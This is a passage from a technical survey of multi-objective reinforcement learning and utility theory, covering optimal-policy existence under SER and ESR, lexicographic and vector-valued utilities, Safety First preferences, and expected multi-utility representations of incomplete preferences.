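The conflict arises because, at the second state, u does not include what the agent has already earned. An extra unit of the first objective raises x² by 2x + 1, so the initial (1,0) adds 9 to the utility of (4,4) but only 1 to that of (0,6). At the second state, the agent should therefore choose (4,4) if it arrives with (1,0), but (0,6) if it starts there with nothing. This utility function is not memoryless, and adding past earnings to the state would remove the conflict.

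Rodriguez-Soto describes policies like the one that chooses (4,4) as contradictory, because they are optimal at the start and then seem to take suboptimal actions. The paper suggests that a designer who finds no policy optimal at all states may want to change the utility function. That seems unnecessary here, since choosing (4,4) gives the user 41 instead of 37. The choice looks wrong only if one ignores the unit already earned. Requiring optimality at all states makes more sense when the agent might start in any state, or when the user will judge each stage separately.

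Under ESR, even with a single reward, a utility function that is an increasing function h of a weighted sum does not guarantee a policy that is optimal at all states. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent first earns 10 and then chooses between 19 for certain and an equal chance of 30 or 10. The utility of a total x is x up to 10, then rises by 19 per unit to reach 200 at 20, and is 10x after that. From the second state, where the first 10 is not counted, the certain 19 has the higher expected utility, 181 against 155, because a total of 10 is worth so little. From the first state, the gamble's worst total is 20, and the gamble is better, with 300 against 290. Under SER, h has no effect on the ranking of policies, but under ESR it determines the user's attitude to risk, which can change with past earnings. The only functions for which Rodriguez-Soto can guarantee a policy that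 is optimal at all states under ESR are weighted sums plus a constant.

At a single state, though, ESR guarantees an optimal policy for any u, however irregular, if the process has a fixed length, there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, and the policy may depend on history. SER does not guarantee this. Under these conditions there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them has the highest expected utility. Every random policy is equivalent to a mix of deterministic ones, so it can't have higher expected utility than the best of them.

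This argument needs only completeness, transitivity and independence. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) similarly proves that a complete and transitive preference over distributions may have no optimal policy, but that adding consistency, a condition closely related to independence, guarantees a deterministic optimal policy.

An optimal policy may not exist when the process never ends. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with one state, γ = 0.1 and two actions that earn (1,0) and (0,1000). The utility of returns x and y is x + y if both are positive and −1/(x + y) otherwise. Taking the first action only once, at the first, second or third step, gives a utility of 112.1, 1,011.2 or 1,101.1. Waiting longer to take it always increases the utility, but never taking it makes the utility negative, so no policy is optimal.

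Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 8 guarantees a stationary optimal policy at any given state if u is continuous. The theorem depends on the unproven Assumption 1, that if some policy can produce a particular discounted return, then some stationary policy can too. Rodriguez-Soto conjectures that this holds in every finite process. The conjecture is true because a policy that picks every action with equal probability can follow any possible path for any number of steps, and discounting makes the rest of the path negligible. Its possible returns, together with their limits, therefore include those of every other policy.

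But the assumption is not enough for the theorem. Suppose there is one state, the two actions give rewards (1,0) and (0,1), γ = 0.5, and u(x,y) = −|x − 1| − |y − 1|. Taking the first action once and the second forever after gives a return of (1,1), which has the highest possible utility, 0. A stationary policy can get close to (1,1) only by chance, so none has an expected utility of 0. Always taking the same action has a utility of −2, and tossing a fair coin at every step has an expected utility of −1.

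If u is continuous, an optimal policy exists at any given state, provided the policy may depend on the past. Take a sequence of policies whose scores approach the supremum. There are finitely many histories of each length, so some subsequence has action probabilities that converge after every history. The limiting policy attains the supremum because late actions hardly affect discounted returns.

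The table shows when an optimal policy is certain to exist. In the all-states columns, the policy depends only on the current state.

| Utility function | SER, one state | SER, all states | ESR, one state | ESR, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing | No | No | Only in processes of fixed length | No |
| Continuous | Yes | No | Yes, but it may need memory | No |
| Strictly increasing function of a weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes, if u is continuous or the process has a fixed length | No |
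| Weighted sum plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Which preferences have a utility function

The second assumption was that every preference has a utility function. A representative utility function reproduces the preference's whole order. Rodriguez-Soto defines a quasi-representative utility function u, which only has to match the preference on the best policies. This means that a policy is optimal for u at a given state exactly when no other policy is preferred to it there.

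For example, suppose an agent chooses between (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the first objective has strict priority. The function 10x + y is quasi-representative, because (1,1) is the best choice under both the function and the agent's preference. It is not representative, because a mix of the last two options with value vector (0.95,1) scores 10.5 and (1,0) scores 10, although the agent prefers (1,0).

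Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 12 states that a complete and transitive preference has a quasi-representative utility function at every state of a finite process if it has a best policy at each state. The best policy may differ between states. The utility function is for the same criterion, SER or ESR, under which the best policies exist. The proof ranks the best results at each state from worst to best and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, with equal numbers for ties, while all other results get 0.

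The construction works under SER because the results are value vectors, and u can assign any number to any vector. For the alloy maker with sites a, b and c, it gives a function that is 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 everywhere else.

But we can write this function down only because we already know that (0.5,0.5) is the best available vector. Rodriguez-Soto suggests that quasi-representative functions help agents learn, but this one doesn't help an agent find the best policy, because (0.49,0.51) and (1,0) both score 0. It also stops working if the environment changes. If a new site yielded (0.6,0.6), the coin toss would still score highest.

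### A counterexample to the ESR half

For ESR, the proof gives each return distribution its own value of E[u(G)] in the same way. This is impossible in general, because u assigns numbers to return vectors, and these numbers fix the expected utility of every distribution, since expectation is linear in the probabilities.

We can check the theorem with a small example that is not in the paper. Suppose the owner of sites a and b has two clients, each of whom wants a different mineral. The owner thinks the fairest policy is to toss a fair coin, and considers a policy better the closer its probability p of choosing a is to 0.5. This preference is complete and transitive and has a unique best policy, so it meets the theorem's conditions. Under ESR, the policy's score is

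p·u(1,0) + (1 − p)·u(0,1).

If the two utilities differ, the best p is 0 or 1, and if they are equal, every p is optimal. No utility function makes the coin toss the only optimal policy, so the ESR half of the theorem is false.

Skalse and Abate describe the same limitation for a single Markovian reward, which cannot make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. They prove that a set of stationary policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if, for some list of permitted actions in each state, it consists of all the policies that choose only permitted actions.

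The owner's preference violates independence. With that axiom added, the ESR half holds, at least for one starting state in a process of fixed length. Under independence, a mix of available lotteries is best exactly when every lottery in it is best. The available lotteries form a shape with flat sides, and the best ones make up a corner, an edge or some other face of it. For each face, some linear function of the probabilities is highest exactly on that face, and every such function is the expectation of some u. The argument doesn't use continuity, so even a preference with no representative utility function can have a quasi-representative one.

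### Objectives that ESR and SER can express

Under SER, the fair coin toss can be optimal, since u(V) can be highest at (0.5,0.5). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani and colleagues, compares SER and ESR more generally, along with 15 other ways of specifying an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The designer may choose both the rewards and u.

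Under ESR, a single reward is as expressive as several, and it can express the expectation of any function from whole runs to numbers. The proof uses a reward that gives every run a different return. For example, if two actions earn 1 and 0 and γ = 0.1, a return that begins 1.011 means that the agent took the first action, then the second, then the first twice. Since each return comes from only one run, the function u can assign any utility to each run.

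Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on arbitrary functions and unlimited numerical precision, which computers don't have. In practice, the advantage of several objectives under ESR is that u can be simple.

Under SER, the designer can define a separate reward for each transition, equal to 1 whenever that transition occurs. The value vector then gives the expected discounted number of times the agent makes each transition. For stationary policies, these counts determine the probabilities of all runs, so SER can reproduce any ranking that ESR produces. This may take many rewards, up to 400 with ten states and four actions.

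SER can also express rankings that ESR can't. A user might want a particular run to happen with a probability of at least 0.5 and not care about any increase beyond that. Under ESR, raising the run's probability is better only if the run has a higher utility than the alternatives, and then any further increase is better too.

The comparison between SER and ESR changes when policies can remember the past. In a process with one state, suppose one agent tosses a coin once to choose an action and repeats it forever, while another tosses a coin at every step. Both have the same expected count of each action, so they tie under SER whatever the rewards and u. But if the two actions yield different minerals, an alloy maker who uses ESR prefers the second agent, because the first never produces both minerals in the same run. This example refutes the conjecture, which Rodriguez-Soto treats as open,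 that SER can reproduce ESR's rankings of such policies.

If only finitely many runs are possible, the extra rankings that SER allows violate the expected-utility axioms, so Subramani and colleagues wonder whether people who accept those axioms would gain much from a more expressive formalism.

### Sets of acceptable policies

Some users only want to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones rather than rank them. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies when a designer can do this by choosing several rewards and a lower bound for each. A policy passes if its value meets every bound.

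No single Markovian reward can express the goal of taking a different action in each of two states, but Miura expresses it with two rewards and a lower bound on the return from each. The first action earns (0,0), the second earns (1,−1), the bounds are 2 and −8, and γ = 0.9. If the process alternates between the states, always taking the first action returns (0,0), which fails the first bound, and always taking the second returns (10,−10), which fails the second. The two acceptable policies return about (4.7,−4.7) and (5.3,−5.3), which meet both bounds. Because the second reward is the negative of the first, the two bounds together require the first return to be between 2 and 8.

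For finite sets of policies, suitable rewards and bounds exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same visit counts as a mix of acceptable ones. This condition is necessary because any mix of policies that meet a bound also meets it. One reward with one bound is enough exactly when no mix of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mix of unacceptable ones. This condition fails in the two-state example, where an equal mix of the acceptable policies and an equal mix of the unacceptable ones both take each action half the time in each state.

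If all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one, several rewards are always enough, and the designer needs at most one per unacceptable policy. The second condition excludes cases where an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in states that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues point out that such policies produce the same distribution over outcomes, so a preference over outcomes must treat them as equally good.

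Miura notes that these sets of acceptable policies can violate independence, which is why lower bounds can express some preferences that expected utility cannot. For example, if the owner of sites a and b requires an average of at least 0.5 of each mineral, only the fair coin toss meets this requirement. But no number of rewards and lower bounds can express the preferences of an owner who accepts a and b but rejects the coin toss, because a mix of two policies that meet the bounds also meets them.

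## Dropping continuity: strict priority between objectives

The theorems so far do not cover the mine owner who gives the first mineral strict priority. This owner's ranking is a lexicographic order, which compares outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity. The owner ranks (1,1) above (1,0) and (1,0) above (0,1), but no gamble between (1,1) and (0,1) is exactly as good as (1,0). Any chance of (0,1) lowers the average yield of the first mineral below 1, which makes the gamble worse than (1,0). Without that chance, the owner gets (1,1), which is better than (1,0).

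### Why one number is not enough

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function from the plane to the real numbers reproduces a lexicographic order. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof. Suppose such a function u exists. For every amount x of the first mineral, u(x,2) is higher than u(x,1), so there is a gap between them on the number line. If x′ is larger than x, then u(x′,1) is higher than u(x,2), so the gap for x′ lies above the gap for x. Since no two gaps overlap and each contains at least one fraction, every amount needs a different fraction. But all fractions can be listed one after another and all real amounts cannot, so there are not enough fractions, and u cannot exist.

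The argument requires a continuous range of amounts. If the first mineral comes only in whole units, x + arctan(y)/π ranks all certain outcomes correctly, because the second term is always between −½ and ½. But this function can misrank lotteries. A 99% chance of (1,1000) and a 1% chance of (0,1000) have an expected utility of about 1.49, while (1,0) for certain has a utility of 1. The owner prefers (1,0) for certain, because it gives 1 unit of the first mineral and the lottery gives an expected 0.99.

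The lexicographic order of the plane has no real-valued utility function, but Rizza (2015) shows that it has very simple utility functions if utilities can include infinitesimals. One example is x + εy, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. A pair of real numbers, compared lexicographically, represents the same order and is easier to compute with.

### Hausner's theorem

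Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that even without continuity, people whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence maximise expected utility, but the utility may be a vector. They prefer the lottery with the higher value in the first entry where the two expected utility vectors differ.

The proof for finitely many outcomes describes a move from lottery M to lottery L by how much it changes each outcome's probability. Independence implies that whether a change is an improvement does not depend on the starting lottery, and that two improvements combine to make another. The improvements therefore form a convex set that excludes the zero change, so some plane through zero has all of them on one side or on the plane itself. This plane defines the first utility function. Under continuity, no improvements lie on the plane, so one utility function is enough. Without continuity,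 some may lie on it, and these leave the first expected utility unchanged. The proof then repeats the argument within the plane to find a second utility function, and continues until no improvements are left. Each round removes one dimension, so n outcomes need at most n − 1 utility functions.

A single utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. A vector of utilities allows more freedom. With two entries, we can replace u₁ by a₁₁u₁ + b₁ and u₂ by a₂₁u₁ + a₂₂u₂ + b₂, as long as a₁₁ and a₂₂ are positive. Adding a multiple of the first entry to the second does not change the ranking of lotteries, because the second matters only when the first entries are equal. We therefore learn nothing by comparing the second entries of two lotteries whose first entries differ.

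The utility function needs one entry for each level of importance in the preferences. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) extends Hausner's theorem and explains how the preferences determine these levels. One improvement is infinitely more important than another if even a tiny chance of the first outweighs a nearly certain chance of the second. Two improvements belong to the same level if neither is infinitely more important than the other. There may be infinitely many levels, and Nakamura describes the utility function that Hausner's axioms yield as infinite-dimensional.

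### Vector rewards over time

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They use the memorylessness axiom from the theory of single rewards, with one addition. An event may also be terminal, which means that nothing after it makes any difference to the person. Preferences then satisfy memorylessness, completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when

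u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here e is the first event, τ is the rest of the run and r(e) is a vector of rewards. The matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. It is lower-triangular (all entries above the diagonal are zero) and its diagonal entries are positive, except for a terminal event, when it is the zero matrix.

The proof follows the one for single rewards, except that putting e in front of a run can now change its utility by any of the transformations that Hausner's theorem allows. With two objectives, the recursion becomes

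u₁(e·τ) = r₁(e) + Γ₁₁(e)u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + Γ₂₁(e)u₁(τ) + Γ₂₂(e)u₂(τ).

The first line cannot include u₂(τ), because the less important objective would then affect comparisons on the more important one. The second line may include u₁(τ), but earlier work left this term out. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), for example, gives each objective only its own discount factor, which makes Γ diagonal. If preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ, Γ simplifies further to γI, so every objective has the discount factor γ.

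The theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also states that the number of entries is finite, but this does not follow from the axioms. Suppose each day has strict priority over all later days, so the person compares two runs by the first day's reward, then by the second day's if the first is equal, and so on. These preferences satisfy every axiom in the theorem, but representing them takes a separate entry for each day. Temporal γ-indifference rules out these preferences. If there are finitely many kinds of event, it also keeps the number of entries finite, because the utility of any run is then a weighted sum of the events' reward vectors.

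### One infinitely bad outcome

McCarthy and colleagues report a common argument against continuity. Suppose you can keep your comfortable life or accept a gamble that gives you an extra dollar but carries some risk of being tortured to death. Continuity requires you to accept the gamble if the risk is small enough. Many people think it is at least reasonable to refuse the gamble, however small the risk.

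*Beyond Scalar Rewards* turns this attitude into an axiom called Safety First. Let o† be a disaster, such as the collapse of the dam, and call a lottery safe if it has no chance of o†. For any safe lotteries L and M and any positive ε,

εo† + (1 − ε)L is worse than M.

Any plan with a chance of a collapse, however small, is worse than every safe plan. The other assumptions are that the person prefers some safe outcomes to others and that continuity still holds among safe lotteries, which therefore have an ordinary utility function u′.

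These assumptions yield exactly two levels. Suppose one plan is safe with probability α and another with a lower probability β. Both plans lead to a collapse with probability at least 1 − α, and by independence we can cancel this shared part. The rest of the first plan is safe, but the rest of the second still has some chance of a collapse, so the first plan is better by Safety First. If α and β are equal, the same cancellation removes the collapse from both plans, and the operator compares their expected utilities given safety.

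The corresponding utility function gives a safe outcome the vector (0, u′) and the disaster the vector (−1, 0). A plan that is safe with probability α then has the expected utility

(α − 1, α × expected u′ given safety).

The factor α in the second entry does not affect the ranking, because the second entry is used only to compare plans with the same α. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains an earlier theorem of this kind. The paper also assumes continuity only among some of the options, and it derives the theorem directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

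Adding memorylessness gives a recursion for events that do not end the run:

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)).

For example, suppose the dam earns a reward of 1 this year, γ is 0.9, and the years after that have the utility vector (−0.1, 5), where the first entry means a 10% chance of collapse. Adding this year gives the vector (−0.1, 5.4). The first entry stays the same, and the second is 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4, where the first 0.9 is the probability of safety and the second is γ. Dividing the second entry by the probability of safety gives the expected utility given safety, which was 5/0.9, or about 5.56, and is now 5.4/0.9 = 6. This matches the reward of 1 plus the discounted later utility, 1 + 0.9 × (5/0.9) = 6.

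Every run with a collapse has the same utility, (−1, 0), so a collapse cancels all the rewards that came before it, and the reward of 1 counts only to the extent that the dam survives. Because the recursion also never discounts the first entry, an operator with these preferences is indifferent between a dam that will certainly collapse next year and one that will certainly collapse after a century of profits.

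This becomes a serious problem if the process never ends. A policy with a constant 0.1% risk of collapse each year eventually leads to collapse, as does one with a 10% risk. Both therefore have the utility (−1, 0), although most people would much prefer the first. One remedy is to count only collapses within a fixed period. Treating later collapses as less bad would also help, but that would create several unsafe outcomes of different value, and this theorem covers only one unsafe outcome.

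### Optimal policies without continuity

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that a finite process with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state, provided that the diagonal entries of Γ are all below 1. The proof first removes every action that is not optimal for the first objective in its state. All the remaining policies are equally good for that objective, so the terms in u₁ are fixed and the second objective becomes an ordinary single-reward problem. Solving it removes more actions, and the proof repeats this step for each remaining objective.

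Constrained problems, in which the agent maximises one objective subject to limits on others, have no such guarantee. The agent may have to randomise, as in the ConSat example, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the process starts. The paper attributes the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic orders satisfy but constraints violate.

The theorem's conclusion holds for Safety First in a finite process if γ(e) is always below 1, although the theorem does not directly cover this case because the first diagonal entry of Γ is exactly 1. Let m(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a disaster from state s, with m equal to 1 once a disaster has happened. Suppose the agent takes only actions that keep the expected value of m the same from one step to the next. The expected value of m then always equals its starting value, so the probability that a disaster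 has happened by any given step cannot exceed that starting value. Every such policy is therefore as safe as possible, and the agent can choose among them by the second objective, which is discounted as usual.

### When a large weight is enough

A designer might prefer to avoid vectors and simply give the first objective a very large weight. In a single finite problem, this produces the right policy. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Among those that fall short of the best possible value on the first objective, let d be the smallest shortfall. Let D be the largest difference between any two policies on the second objective. If w is greater than D/d, then maximising

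wV₁ + V₂

gives the same optimal policies as the lexicographic order. Falling short on the first objective costs at least wd, which is more than the second objective can ever make up. Random choices don't change this, because their value vectors are mixes of those of deterministic policies.

Suppose the mine owner has three options: site a, which yields (1,0); a richer version of site b, which yields (0,1000); and leaving the equipment idle, which yields (0,0). Then d is 1 and D is 1000, so any weight above 1000 on the first objective selects site a.

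However, no weight reproduces the owner's whole ranking. If the owner chooses a with probability p and otherwise leaves the equipment idle, the value vector is (p,0). The owner prefers this to b for every positive p, but the weighted sum ranks it above b only if wp is greater than 1000. With a weight of one million, the sum wrongly ranks b above the policy with p = 0.0005. With a larger weight, the same error occurs at smaller values of p. This is why a weighted sum can be quasi-representative, in Rodriguez-Soto's sense, without being representative.

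*Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But the mistakes can matter if learning stops early, and a weight that is large enough today may be too small if site b becomes richer. To choose the weight, the designer also has to know something about d and D in advance. Skalse and Abate similarly note that approximating a lexicographic order with weights requires knowing beforehand the highest values the agent can achieve.

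The argument also needs the number of deterministic policies to be finite. Suppose a robot can choose any t from 0 to 1, where a higher t saves time t but adds a risk of t². If avoiding risk has strict priority over saving time, the robot chooses t = 0. With a weight w on risk, the weighted sum is t − wt², which is highest at t = 1/(2w) for any w of at least ½, so the robot still takes some risk however large w is.

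*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) gives a finite example in which no weights single out the lexicographic policy. This does not contradict the argument above, because a large weight works only if the order of priority is the same in every state, and in the example the first objective has priority in some states and the second in others.

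### Ties, tolerance and slack

A practical objection to lexicographic orders is that the lower objectives almost never affect the agent's choice, because they only break exact ties and learned estimates almost never match exactly. If an agent estimates that one action is worth 7.0001 on the first objective and another is worth 7.0000, it takes the action worth 7.0001, however the two compare on the other objectives.

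Some ties arise from the structure of the problem. If the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to reach it quickly, many routes may be certain to reach the goal and therefore tie on the first objective. Similarly, the choice between two turbines may have no effect on whether the dam collapses. An agent that learns from noisy data still needs a way to recognise these ties.

Skalse and colleagues therefore use a tolerance τ. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose estimated value on the first objective is within τ of the best, then does the same among these actions for the second objective, and so on. They prove that the agent eventually learns a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. This condition presumably refers to nonzero differences, since it would otherwise exclude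 exact ties, the only cases where the lower objectives matter. The designer usually can't know the smallest difference in advance. With a larger τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 if τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

Their second family of algorithms resembles the large-weight method but finds the weights during training, so the designer doesn't have to work out a large enough weight beforehand. When the first objective falls more than τ below the level it has already reached, the algorithm raises that objective's weight. Otherwise, the weight can fall again. More recently, *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* introduced an algorithm with a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best strategy.

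Wray and colleagues consider strict priority too rigid because it rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving. They therefore allow the agent some slack, δ, which is the most it may give up on one objective to improve the next. To stay within this limit, the agent keeps only actions whose value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best in each state. In the worst case, it loses that amount at every step, and the discounted losses add up to δ.

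They tested the method on road maps of ten cities, with a car that can drive itself on main roads. The car should minimise travel time when its driver is alert and fatigue when the driver is tired, with a slack of ten seconds. In the Boston example, the car took a direct route when the driver was alert and a longer route that allowed self-driving when the driver was tired. Planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as with a weighted sum.

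Slack makes lexicographic orders more practical, but the resulting preferences no longer satisfy the assumptions of Hausner's theorem. Suppose the slack is 0.5 and three plans have the values A = (10, 1), B = (9.6, 2) and C = (9.2, 3). The agent picks B over A because B is within 0.5 of A on the first objective and better on the second. It picks C over B for the same reason. But it picks A over C because C is 0.8 worse on the first objective, more than the slack allows. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, not even a vector-valued one.

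When all three plans are available, the agent measures slack from A and chooses B. If A becomes unavailable, it measures slack from B and chooses C, even though it would not have chosen A. Within the slack limit, the agent also accepts any loss on the first objective for any gain on the second, so it would give up 0.49 on the first to gain 0.001 on the second.

A fixed threshold avoids the cycle. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which an action is acceptable if its value is above a given number. This standard stays the same when other options disappear, but the designer must know what level is achievable. Skalse and colleagues see not needing this knowledge as an advantage of strict priority.

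### Tiny risks

Even with perfect estimates, strict priority can lead to extreme behaviour. If keeping water in the reservoir raises the probability of a collapse by one in a billion, an operator who follows Safety First will drain it and produce no electricity. The person who refuses to risk torture for a dollar faces a similar difficulty, since people regularly accept a small risk of a terrible accident when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

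Nearly every real-world action slightly changes the probability of some disaster, so the lower objectives would hardly ever matter. A person with lexicographic preferences would then behave almost exactly like someone who maximises only the first entry. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* interprets an ordinary utility function as the first entry of such preferences, so being indifferent between two options means not caring enough about the difference to give up any chance of something more important.

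*Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where no trade-off is possible, and that such cases may be less common in practice. It suggests using them to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the system can affect. This seems a better fit than the dam, because many of the system's actions may have no effect on whether it stays inside. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the same strict ordering to agents that learn from recorded data, with one or more safety objectives ahead of performance.

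Small risks are harder to handle when an agent has to learn them from experience, because it would need millions of runs to tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of two in a million. Under Safety First, that difference outweighs everything else. Skalse and colleagues also point out that their algorithms make only the final policy safe, not the agent's behaviour while it is learning.

A designer who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of collapse to supply a city with electricity for a year is willing to trade safety for electricity at some rate. An ordinary utility function with a very large penalty for collapse describes this designer's preferences better than a lexicographic order does.

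## Dropping completeness: sets of utility functions

A designer may accept that safety and electricity trade off at some rate without having a particular rate in mind. They may then be unable to rank two plans when one is slightly safer and the other produces slightly more electricity. Their preferences violate completeness, though they can still satisfy transitivity and independence.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose a mine owner ranks neither (3,1) nor (1,4) above the other. If the owner is indifferent, they will prefer the first option once it is raised to (3.1,1). If the owner cannot compare the two, they will probably still rank neither above the other after the change. The forum post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this kind of incomparability a preferential gap.

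Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for people with incomplete preferences. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) explains that Aumann looked for a single function u such that E[u] is higher under L than under M if a person strictly prefers L, and equal if they are indifferent. The converse need not hold, because L may have a higher expected utility even when the person cannot compare the two.

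For an owner who only wants higher averages of both minerals, x + y and x + 5y are both such functions. Maximising either one gives a policy that the owner has no reason to reject. This is enough for a designer who needs one acceptable policy, but the function doesn't identify the other acceptable policies. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated, but holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

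### The expected multi-utility theorem

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can describe incomplete preferences fully. Under their axioms, there is a set U such that

L ⪰ M exactly when E[u(G)] under L is at least E[u(G)] under M for every u in U.

If all the utility functions in the set rank two lotteries the same way, the person ranks them that way too. Otherwise, the person cannot compare the lotteries.

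The theorem keeps transitivity and independence, and replaces completeness with the trivial requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself. It also needs a different continuity axiom: if Lₙ ⪰ Mₙ for every n, and these lotteries converge to L and M, then L ⪰ M. The earlier axiom is too strong here because the owner ranks (1,1) above (1,0) and (1,0) above (0,0), so it would require some mix of (1,1) and (0,0) to be exactly as good as (1,0). No mix is, since each has a value vector of the form (p,p).

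With finitely many outcomes, the proof uses changes in the outcomes' probabilities, as the proof of Hausner's theorem does. Let C be the set of all changes that lead to a lottery at least as good as the starting one, together with all positive multiples of these changes. As before, whether a change leads to a lottery at least as good doesn't depend on the starting lottery, and sums of changes in C are also in C, so C is a convex cone. By the new continuity axiom, C also includes its boundary.

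For any change d outside C, some plane through zero has C on one side and d strictly on the other. The plane's equation assigns a number to each outcome, so it defines a utility function u. No change in C lowers the expectation of u, but d does. Let U be the set of all utility functions whose expectation no change in C lowers. Then L ⪰ M exactly when every u in U gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If preferences are complete, C contains each change or its reverse, so one utility function is enough.

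The preferences determine the set U up to adding constants to its members, rescaling them, and including weighted averages and limits of them.

The original theorem covers all probability distributions over a compact set of outcomes, with continuous utility functions. Discounted returns with bounded rewards fit this setting. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open whether a similar theorem holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results over an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proves that it holds if the set of outcomes is countable and fails if it is uncountable. The hard step is showing that C is closed. When the set of outcomes is uncountable, C can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members and still not be closed in the sense that the proof requires.

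### Deriving the solution sets

Further axioms limit what U can contain. Suppose the owner judges policies by V alone and wants more of each mineral. Any two lotteries with the same value vector are then equally good to the owner, so every u in U must give them the same expected utility. As in the argument for complete preferences, each u must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and its weights cannot be negative because the owner wants more of each mineral. So if one policy Pareto-dominates another, every u in U gives it at least as high an expected utility.

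U determines how many other comparisons the owner makes. If U contains every non-negative weighted sum, the relation is exactly Pareto dominance. The amounts of the first and second minerals are themselves weighted sums, so unanimity requires both averages to be at least as high, and when they are, every other non-negative weighted sum is at least as high on average too. This owner makes the fewest comparisons the axioms allow, while an owner with only one function in U makes every possible comparison.

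Other owners can only put limits on the relative value of the two minerals. Site c beats a only if the second mineral is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the first, and it beats b only if the first is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the second. An owner who is sure that neither mineral is worth more than 1.5 times the other ranks both a and b above c. If the limit is 2 instead of 1.5, the owner can't compare c with either a or b.

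The Pareto front is thus the set of policies that the least decisive owner cannot rule out. More decisive owners who satisfy the same axioms, and strictly prefer more of each mineral, rule out the same policies and possibly others. This justification lets the user keep independence by giving up completeness, whereas under the one that assumes an unknown utility function under SER, a user who chose c from the three sites had to violate independence.

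If the owner cares about more than averages but still wants more of each mineral, U can contain any increasing function. If U contains all of them, the relation is standard first-order stochastic dominance.

The distributional undominated set (DUS) requires another axiom. For two objectives, if x > x₀ and y > y₀, the person must consider an even chance of (x,y₀) or (x₀,y) at least as good as an even chance of (x₀,y₀) or (x,y). This restricts U to the utility functions of multivariate risk-averse people. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* proves that all such people prefer a policy to any policy that it distributionally dominates.

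The converse is also true. A function that is −1 when neither return exceeds v and 0 otherwise is a limit of such functions, so if one policy is better than another according to all of them, the condition on joint distribution functions holds. Weighted sums are also in the class, so the two policies must differ in the distribution of at least one objective. The DUS therefore contains every policy for which no alternative is better according to all of these functions.

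| Axioms added to the theorem's | Largest possible U | Policies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only V matters, and more is better | Non-negative weighted sums | Pareto front |
| More is better | Increasing functions | Those that no policy stochastically dominates |
| More is better, plus the axiom about even chances (two objectives) | Increasing functions with a non-positive cross-derivative | DUS |

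The alloy maker would reject the first row because only the averages matter in it, and the third because it requires the wrong preference between the two 50-50 gambles.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Incomplete preferences don't determine what to choose when several options remain. One rule, maximality, permits any option to which the person prefers no other available option. Another, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best for at least one u in U. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility for people who are unsure about probabilities. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) defines his version as choosing options that maximise expected utility under at least one probability distribution in a set.

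Let U contain all positive weighted sums, and suppose the owner accepts only deterministic policies. Site c is maximal because it beats a by 0.4 to 0.3 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and beats b by the same margin with the weights swapped. But no single pair of weights makes c at least as good as both, so c is not E-admissible. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes the same difference for probabilities, explaining that under maximality, the probability that supports an option may depend on the rival. From the same preferences, maximality gives the Pareto front, {a, b, c}, and E-admissibility gives {a, b}, which is also the convex coverage set.

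If the owner accepts random choices, the coin toss dominates c, and both rules exclude c. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that the rules agree whenever there are only two options or the options form a convex set, as they do with randomisation.

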